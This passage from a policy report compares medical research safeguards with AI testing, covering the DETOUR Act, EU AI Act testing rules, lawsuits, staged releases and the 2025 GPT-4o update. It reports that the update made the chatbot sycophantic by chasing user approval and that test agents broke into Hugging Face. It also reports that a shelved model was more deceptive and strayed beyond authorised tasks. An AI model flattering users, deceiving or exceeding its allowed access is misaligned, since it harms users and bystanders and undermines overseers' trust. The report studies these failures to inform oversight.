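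A company would have needed each user's express consent before dividing its users into groups for such an experiment. Agreement to general terms of service would not have counted, so Facebook could not have relied on its Data Use Policy. Consent from anyone under 17 would not have counted either, which would in effect have kept children and most teenagers out of these experiments. If a company discovered that it lacked valid consent and could not get it within two business days, it would have had to delete the data or, if it could not do that, stop the research.

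The bill would also have required companies, at least every 90 days, to tell the users involved the general purpose of the research and to tell the public about any covered experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Outsiders could then have learned of experiments that companies never published.

Each company would have had to set up an independent review board with authority to approve covered experiments, require changes or reject them. The company would have designated the board, which Senator Warner's office (2023) described as internal. To protect the board's independence, the bill would have required the company to register it with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to disclose its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, as well as how the board reported to management. The FTC would also have had two years to write standards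 protecting boards from improper influence. The bill set no minimum number of outside members, so the boards' independence would have depended largely on those standards.

The restriction to emotions would have left large gaps. The bill clearly covered an experiment like Facebook's. But a chatbot company comparing two personalities could have argued that it wanted to change how long people talked, not how they felt. An experiment in hidden political persuasion could also have fallen outside the bill, because it aims to change opinions. The bill also would not have covered Koko, which was far too small, or the Zurich researchers, who did not run Reddit.

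American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* argued that the bill's ambiguous language would let the FTC second-guess every design decision and, on the broadest reading, make nearly all large websites presumptively illegal. That worry fits the bill's ban on interfaces that impair "user autonomy" to obtain consent or data better than it fits the section on experiments, which applies more narrowly. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *DETOUR Act* (2023).

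### Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU law closest to a system of prior approval for AI experiments. It regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its high-risk category includes systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing these systems on people before they go on the market. It covers tests outside a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which a company can develop and test a new system under an authority's supervision. Article 60 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

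Suppose a company has built a program that ranks job applicants and wants to test it with a real employer. The current text in AI Act Explorer's *Article 60* requires the company to send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. Like a research protocol, the plan describes the test's aims, methods, participants, location, length and monitoring. The company and the employer must agree in writing on who is responsible for what, and qualified people must oversee the test.

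Applicants must give informed consent beforehand. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and may ask the company to delete their personal data. The employer must be able to reverse or disregard the program's rankings. The test may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months, though the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and take immediate measures to reduce the danger. If it doesn't take those measures immediately, it must suspend the test until it does, or end it. The authority may inspect the test without warning.

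Much of this resembles medical research law, but the two systems differ in who decides and on what grounds.

| Safeguard | Articles 60 and 61 | Medical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A market surveillance authority | An ethics board |
| If the reviewer does not answer | The test counts as approved after 30 days, unless national law does not allow tacit approval | The study cannot start |
| Weighing of risks and benefits | Not among the listed conditions | Required by the Common Rule, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Oviedo Convention |
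| Registration | An EU database, normally closed to the public for these tests | A public database, under the Declaration |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six | None, but the Common Rule requires yearly review of many riskier studies |
| What people learn before consenting | The test's nature, aims, duration and "possible inconvenience", and their rights | Similar information, and also the foreseeable risks |
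| Withdrawal | At any time, without a reason | At any time |
| Reversal | People can have the system's outputs reversed or disregarded | No general equivalent |
| Serious harm | The company reports it, then reduces the danger, suspends the test or ends it | Researchers report it, and the board can suspend or end the study |
| Results | The company notifies the authority of the final outcomes | Researchers publish them, including negative ones, under the Declaration |
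| Compensation | Existing liability law applies | The Declaration requires it for harm from taking part, without mentioning fault |

The approval rules are the weakest part of Article 60 by medical standards. If the authority does not respond within a month, perhaps because it is overworked, the test is approved. The article also does not require the authority to consider whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Product inspectors may know a lot about technical standards but much less about how, say, a rejected applicant with a disability might experience the test. Article 60 requires "appropriate" protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but leaves the details to the company and the authority.

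The consent rules are stricter about how companies obtain consent than about which risks they must disclose. *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires concise, clear and understandable information. The company must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. But Article 61 mentions only inconvenience, while the Common Rule refers to foreseeable risks. A company could probably meet the literal requirement without telling applicants that the program might wrongly reject them, although it would then struggle to show that they were properly informed.

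Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. The ban on negative effects is stricter than the Common Rule's consent waiver, which allows up to minimal risk.

Registration gives the public little information about these tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* lists what a company must enter and keep up to date, starting with an identification number and the company's contact details. But under Article 71(4) of the Act, only the authorities and the European Commission can see these entries unless the company agrees to publish them. Journalists and researchers therefore cannot use the database to find tests with unpublished results, as they can with registered medical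 trials.

The reversibility requirement is the only safeguard that goes beyond the medical rules. It suits software that makes decisions about people, since an employer, for example, can throw away a ranking and read the applications again. It would be much harder to meet for a companion chatbot, because nobody can reverse the effect of a conversation on a lonely person.

Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require. A company that tests an AI medical device may therefore have to satisfy both an ethics committee and a market surveillance authority. A company that tests the program that ranks applicants may need only the authority's approval.

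### The changes of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 60 began to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The amendment extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, but did not change Article 61.

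The amendment also added a separate article for another group of products, including vehicles and machinery. Under AI Act Explorer's *Article 60a*, each member state may choose whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. A state that allows them must require a testing plan agreed with an authority, informed consent and most of the other conditions in Article 60. It need not require registration in the EU database or reversible outputs. Reversibility was probably hard to require, because a company cannot undo a movement that a robot arm has already made, but omitting it removes a safeguard from tests in which physical injury is more likely.

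The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

The sixteen-month delay seems to have created a perverse incentive to skip testing, because it postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements but not Article 60. Until December 2027, the company with the ranking program can apparently put it on the market without meeting those requirements. If it tests the program first under Article 60, it needs an approved plan and every applicant's consent. A private company that sells early also benefits later, since the requirements will apply to a system already on the market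 only if its design changes significantly. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply whether or not the company tests first.

### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 60 would not cover most of the tests in this report's earlier cases. It covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot or a companion for adults is usually not one, because its developer does not offer it for a listed use. It also covers only tests that take place before a system reaches the market. This excludes A/B tests on existing products, and it excludes general releases because a release puts the model on the market.

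Developers of general-purpose models have other duties under the Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can demand access to a system, inspect the company's premises and impose fines. It uses these powers to investigate suspected breaches, whereas an ethics board decides whether a test may go ahead before anyone is exposed to it.

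Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts two kinds of research altogether. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls these the scientific-use and development-phase exemptions.

The scientific-use exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. A university is exempt if it builds a system only to study cancer images in its laboratory, but not if it buys a commercial diagnostic system and uses it only for research, because the developer built that system for another purpose. Meszaros and colleagues consider it unclear whether the exemption applies when developers start building a tool to detect skin cancer in patients and later decide to use it only for research. EU law has no single definition of scientific research, and companies often fund or take part in university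 projects, so a developer may be able to present a commercial project as a scientific one.

The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not define those conditions directly. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a system in a hospital room that records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to the developer's laboratory, without showing any doctor its predictions. This may still be a real-world test that needs approval and consent if the developer intends the system for diagnosis, but it may not be if the developer is only checking the hardware or the data connection.

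Meszaros and colleagues also describe ways a company might try to evade the rules. A company in Belgium could hire a firm in India to test its model on patients there, or a developer could submit one part of a system for approval and feed the results to other parts still in the laboratory. They think such strategies are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU even when the provider is elsewhere. But if the system affected nobody in the EU during the test, the Indian patients would depend on Indian law for protection.

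One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs) states that all research and development should follow recognised ethical and professional standards (AI Act Explorer). But recitals are not binding on their own. Interoperable Europe reported that companies and others affected by the Act had asked for clearer guidance on the research exemptions.

The development-phase exemption would also normally cover an internal test of whether a model can break into a simulated network. The developer would then need no outside approval under the AI Act, even though the model could harm bystanders if it escaped.

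### Lawsuits after the harm

People can also challenge a test or a release after it has happened. An early attempt came after the Facebook study, when a July 2014 letter from the University of Maryland's law school (2014) urged the FTC to investigate whether Facebook had engaged in unfair and deceptive trade practices by "conducting unethical research on its users".

The lawsuits that American states and campaigners brought against AI developers in autumn 2026 rest on other grounds. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that their central allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage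 suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

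Four days later, California sued OpenAI over an internal test. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The state claimed that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

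None of these reported claims requires proof that a company experimented on the public, so lawsuits can be used in more cases than ethics review. The attorneys general can argue that OpenAI misled its customers about a dangerous product, which would be unlawful whether or not ChatGPT's release was research meant to produce generalizable knowledge.

But liability after the fact has serious weaknesses as a substitute for prior review. Someone usually has to be harmed, notice the harm and prove what caused it. A user who never learns about an A/B test cannot sue over it, and a small harm spread over millions of people may not be worth any one person's legal costs. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage a company from studying its product's effects, because the results could become evidence against it. An ethics board can require the company to monitor those effects as a condition of approval.

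The nonprofits' suit comes closest to prior review, since they are asking a court to act before the catastrophe they fear. But they want it to halt the most advanced development at five companies, whereas a review board normally examines one protocol and can send it back for changes. A judge who thought a halt too drastic might have no practical way to order the detailed, continuing supervision that a board provides.

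Current ethics review would probably not have protected Hugging Face, which was a bystander to OpenAI's test and not a human subject. Its main legal protection was the possibility of a claim after the break-in.

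## How would trial phases, monitoring and stopping rules work for a model release?

Drug developers try to discover harms while only a few people have taken the drug. They give it to a handful of volunteers, wait, review the results, and then decide whether to give it to more people. An AI company can release a model in the same way, and some companies partly do. This method works badly for harms that are too rare to appear in a small group or too slow to appear before the next group starts.

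### Trial phases and the first dose

The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes four phases.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find out how much of the drug people tolerate and what its immediate side effects are | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Collect more safety data and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
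| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and look for rarer or slower side effects | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety once the drug is on sale | Not applicable |

Multiplying the percentages shows that about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. An AI company that ran real phases would also have to accept that it might spend a lot of money on a model and never release it.

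Phases limit how many people take part in a trial, but not how quickly the first few receive the drug. On 13 March 2006, a research company in London gave infusions to eight healthy men, 10 minutes apart. Six received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system and that nobody had taken before, and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. By the time the first man felt ill, most or all of the others had already received their dose. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill. They survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

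The trial had passed two reviews. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the British medicines regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval between doses. The local ethics committee asked sensible questions about payment, tuberculosis screening and the drug's toxicology, but it did not query the plan to dose eight men within two hours, even though it had seen a statement that a dangerous immune reaction was unlikely but possible. If the researchers had waited two hours after giving the first man the drug, they would probably have spared the other five who received it.

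Regulators now expect such a wait. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* advises researchers to start each group with one person on the drug, or with one on the drug and one on placebo. They then observe these people and review the data before dosing the rest of the group. They must also review each group's data before moving to the next group. The protocol can allow a longer review, but shortening it requires a formal amendment.

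The London doses were staggered, but the next dose was given before the harm from the previous one had time to appear. A staged release can have the same fault. A company that gives an update to 1% of its users on Monday and to everyone on Wednesday could catch a crash or an offensive reply, but not emotional dependence that develops over two months. Van de Poel's condition that developers scale up deliberately should therefore include a waiting time between stages as well as a series of group sizes. The company should base the waiting time on the slowest serious harm it has reason to expect.

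A company would also have to decide what counts as a dose. For a companion chatbot, the dose could be hours of use per day, or how much the chatbot remembers about a person. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, it could be the agent's permissions. The company might first let the agent read a user's email, then write drafts, then send messages, and finally spend money. Raising permissions in steps is probably the closest AI equivalent to raising a dose, because the possible damage grows with each step and the company decides when to take the next one.

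### Who watches the results, and when must they stop?

An ethics board can review a trial while it runs, but it generally doesn't see separate results for people on the drug and people on placebo. Many trials therefore also have a monitoring board. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes this board as a group of experts who regularly examine the accumulating data and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in July 2026, so the 2006 version remains in place.

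The company running the trial appoints the board, but the members should have no other financial relationship with that company or its direct competitors. A board may have as few as three members, but it needs a statistician. A charter written in advance specifies what the board will examine and how often. The people running the trial normally do not see the comparison between the groups, because knowing which group is doing better could affect how they recruit patients or lead them to change the trial's design. In an AI company, the same team may build a new version, watch its test results every day and decide whether to launch it.

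A monitoring board only advises the company, which makes the decision. FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research that an ethics board has allowed to proceed without consent from every participant. This exception is relevant to AI because people in an A/B test have usually not agreed to take part either.

Stopping rules leave less to the company's judgment. For trials on healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency wants dosing to stop after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less dangerous reactions in two people in the same group. The protocol must specify whether the stop is temporary or final. If a dose triggers one of the rules that limit dose increases, the researchers may not simply try the same dose again on new people.

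A company would have to change the single-reaction rule before applying it to a chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's estimates from October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Each week about 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. In a pilot with 1,000 typical users, one or two people would show suicidal signs in an average week. A rule that stopped the pilot at the first such conversation would halt it in its first week about 78% of the time, even if the new version was harmless.

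The FDA distinguishes two kinds of adverse events. Some are so unusual without a drug that a single case suggests the drug caused it. Others, such as heart attacks among older patients, happen anyway, and only a comparison between groups can show whether the drug causes more of them. An AI company could write a stopping rule for each kind. If a chatbot gives a suicidal person instructions for suicide, or an agent enters a stranger's computer system, the logs show what the model did, and one case should be enough to stop the release. For loneliness, psychosis or suicidal thoughts in general, the company needs to compare rates among users of the new version with rates among users of another version.

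Checking these comparisons repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If a company tests for a difference at the usual 5% level five times during a trial, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm when the two versions are identical. Statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Boards usually accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than for stopping because of benefit, since continuing a harmful trial is the worse mistake. A board can also recommend changing a trial instead of stopping it, such as by excluding a group at special risk, lowering the dose or warning participants. A chatbot company might exclude teenagers, limit conversation length or turn off the memory feature.

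### The arithmetic of rare harms

If a company gives a new model to n people and none of them is harmed, it can be 95% confident that the risk per person is no higher than 3/n, as long as n is more than about 30. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, and for a small p this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation.

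The table applies the rule to a product with 800 million users.

| People in the test, none harmed | The risk could still be as high as | Harmed among 800 million users at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 24 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 |
| 8 million | About 1 in 2.7 million | 300 |

A pilot with 3,000 people is as large as the biggest phase 3 trials in the FDA's guide, and it could still miss a harm that would affect 800,000 users. Drug trials have the same weakness, which is one reason for phase 4 monitoring after approval. But a new drug usually reaches patients gradually, through doctors who prescribe it for a particular illness, whereas an AI company can send an update to hundreds of millions of people in two days.

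These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the people in the test resemble everyone else, the harm has had time to happen and the company notices every case. If it notices only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many people, so ruling out a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take about three million. Volunteers who sign up to try new features may be more confident with technology, and less isolated, than the users most likely to be harmed.

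The rule of three works only for harms that would not otherwise occur. For common problems, the company has to detect an increase. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and a new version raises this to 0.165%, a tenth more. Among 800 million users, that is another 120,000 people each week. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

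where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.00165, the answer is about 1.1 million people in each group.

A smaller test, with 10,000 people in each group, would be nearly useless for this purpose. The company would expect 15 cases in one group and between 16 and 17 in the other, but chance alone commonly moves such counts up or down by four. The test could reliably detect only a much larger effect, roughly a rise from 0.15% to 0.35%.

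Software that searches for cases makes mistakes too. If 0.07% of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a program flags all of them but also one in every thousand other users, it will produce about 560,000 correct flags and 800,000 false ones. False flags appear in both groups of an A/B test, so they do not favour either version, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Clinicians would have to read a sample of the conversations to learn how often the program was wrong.

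No university could recruit 2.2 million people to study one chatbot update, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so with less than 1% of them. Only the companies therefore have enough data to detect small increases in serious harm, and outsiders can check the results only if a company lets them. This is a good argument for giving a monitoring board direct access to the company's data, because a board that saw only the product team's summary could not discover that the team had measured the wrong thing.

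### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI measured the wrong thing when it tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how the company's engineers built many candidate versions of a model, which OpenAI narrowed to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on some of its users. The winner was a version known internally as HH, whose answers users preferred and which they were more likely to come back to daily.

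OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second account, says its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these measures harm, and a flattering chatbot could do well on all of them. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well in a test of users' approval, so the good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

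OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and its praise was over the top. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder: some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became part of the formal test results. If so, OpenAI had the warning it needed but no procedure that required the people deciding on the launch to address it.

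OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. It does not name the people responsible in either of its accounts. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for his product team. The company's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

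The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model. The full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

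OpenAI therefore withdrew the update within days of its full release. But the version it restored, GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why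 OpenAI should have been measuring distress before April. But they can't be used to estimate how much harm HH did, since it was available to everyone for only a few days, or how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### What medical safeguards could have changed

A protocol would have required OpenAI to write down, before the A/B test began, what result would prevent a launch. It could have said that a serious objection from the Model Behavior team would block the update until someone investigated it. Drug developers must show that a drug is good enough, and they may end up with nothing to sell. OpenAI was instead choosing the best of a handful of candidates, so one was always likely to be chosen. However, OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. If developers could decide which updates were minor, it would probably have classified this one as minor and avoided a full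 review.

A harm endpoint, meaning a harmful outcome that the test is designed to measure, would have helped most. Researchers could have written prompts in which a user proposes a terrible business plan or claims to receive secret messages, and counted how often each version encouraged the user. They could have done the same count in a sample of real conversations. Such a test can be small because sycophancy is common. If one version flattered people inappropriately in 5% of conversations and another in 8%, about 1,060 conversations from each would be enough to detect the difference, using the same formula that gave 1.1 million users for the suicidal signs.

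Drug researchers use a similar shortcut when they measure a change in the blood that may come before an illness. The early sign may not predict the harm, and nobody could be sure from a sycophancy score how many users would become delusional. But a company can delay an update that encourages delusions more often than the last one did without knowing that number. It can also improve the replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards.

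A monitoring board would probably not have stopped the release faster than OpenAI did. The FDA warns that a board may be of little value in a very short trial, which can end before the members meet. It suggests pauses, as in the staggered dosing of a new drug. If OpenAI had kept HH at 1% of users for a month, a board would have had time to read conversations and ask why users of one version were returning more often. Staff might also have told the board about their doubts.

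The board could have made a bigger difference after the rollback. OpenAI's employees had a strong reason to be satisfied with GG, which was better than HH and better at maths than its predecessors. Independent board members would have had less reason to accept it as a safe baseline. An A/B test between HH and GG could have shown which was more sycophantic, but if both were harmful, it could not have shown how harmful. OpenAI needed to compare their users with users of a much older version, or with people who did not use a chatbot, to measure that harm.

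The board's advice would still not have been binding, and OpenAI had already rejected one warning because the usage figures were good. But a written recommendation from outsiders would have been harder to ignore than a remark that the model felt off, particularly if the board had to send a copy to a regulator.

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for interested users and better announcements of small updates. These are improvements, but OpenAI alone still judged whether it was keeping its promises. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included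 raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Two trials of chatbots in 2025

Two studies published in 2025 tested chatbots under much more controlled conditions. In one, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for about a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or to different kinds of voice, because OpenAI's staff worried that a humanlike voice would make people more attached to the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

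That finding is worrying but hard to interpret. The researchers chose who would use voice, but the participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether the average participant would have been better off without one. Researchers could test whether heavy use makes people lonelier by randomly giving some people a daily time limit.

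The other study tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the chatbot for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Because only one group had the chatbot, the trial gives better evidence about cause than the finding on heavy ChatGPT use. However, some of the benefit may have come from attention and hope, which a waiting list doesn't provide. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in if a participant was in danger or the chatbot gave a bad answer.

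The Therabot trial resembles an early drug trial, with a specific treatment, a known group of patients and staff on hand. It shows that researchers can test a chatbot this way, but its safety record is weak evidence of how safe a general release would be. If none of the 106 people had suffered a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still have been almost 3%. With no cases among 981 people, it could still have been about 0.3%, or 2.4 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Most of those users also have no clinician reading their conversations.

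### Where the medical model fits badly

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but companies keep changing their models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a phase 3 trial, which takes one to four years, would have ended long after the version it began with was replaced. A company could keep a few hundred thousand users on an old version for comparison, if those users agreed and the company still fixed dangerous faults. It could also study features that its versions share, such as memory or a warm manner, because those results would stay useful for longer than results about a single version.

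OpenAI's experience also shows why testing each change separately is not enough. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Doctors face the same problem when patients take several drugs. Before a release, the company has to test the exact combination that users will receive.

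A trial protocol can include a harm as an endpoint only if somebody has thought of it. OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus because the company had not seen as much of that use even a year before, so a trial protocol from 2024 might have left it out. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees had argued in 2020 about emotionally vulnerable people who used OpenAI's technology through Replika, a companion app. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. A board that read complaints and a random sample of conversations, without a fixed list of harms, might have noticed the new use sooner, although it would need strict privacy rules.

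Stopping can also cause harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Researchers who stop a drug may have to reduce the dose gradually and keep monitoring the patient. A company that ends a test of a companion chatbot might similarly have to warn users and give them time to adjust, unless the chatbot is putting someone in immediate danger.

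Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop the release, because it cannot recall the copies. It also can't see most of the conversations, so it could not run the comparisons that would reveal a rare harm. Any trial phases would have to come before publication. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if the results were good. That would catch some harms to ordinary users, but it would reveal much less about what people might do after removing the model's safeguards.

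### Companies' own stages and stops in 2026

In 2026 AI companies staged and stopped some releases on their own initiative. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to selected organisations so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. This resembles an early trial phase because few people had access and the company knew who they were. But the danger came from malicious users, and the selected organisations were unlikely to be malicious, so their good behaviour could not show that a wider release would be safe. Testing with skilled security teams would also reveal very little about how the model affects other users, such as lonely teenagers.

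OpenAI made a clearer stopping decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

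The decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company under heavy competition can hold back a model because of its behaviour, which OpenAI had failed to do with HH. In medical terms, the model failed before phase 1, because it had not yet been released to the public. Stopping a model at that stage protects users completely but does not always protect bystanders, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown that July. A stopping rule for internal tests would have to halt every agent as soon as one reached a system outside the simulation, much as one serious reaction halts a trial on healthy volunteers.

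OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a drug developer changes a drug after a failed trial, the regulator can compare the old and new results to see what improved. A monitoring board with access to the tests of both Astra models could do the same and check whether the second model met the standard the first one failed.

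## Can users and bystanders give informed consent?

Monitoring and stopping rules limit the harm a test does, but they do not give the people in it a say, as informed consent does in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one person agreeing that another may do something to them, under a particular description of the act. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to a biopsy. Requiring consent gives someone with no medical training a veto over what doctors or researchers want to do to them.

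Consent is valid only if the person is able to make the decision, has received the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily. A research participant must also be able to withdraw later. Most adults are able to decide whether to use a chatbot, so doubts about their consent concern whether they receive the relevant information, understand it, agree voluntarily and can withdraw.

### What a user agrees to by accepting the terms

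Under the Common Rule, consent must begin with a short account of the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. Researchers must also identify any experimental procedures and describe the foreseeable risks. A chatbot's terms of service mostly cover other matters, such as who owns the text, what users may not do and how to settle disputes. A clause saying the company may test new features does not describe any particular test, and neither did Facebook's Data Use Policy.

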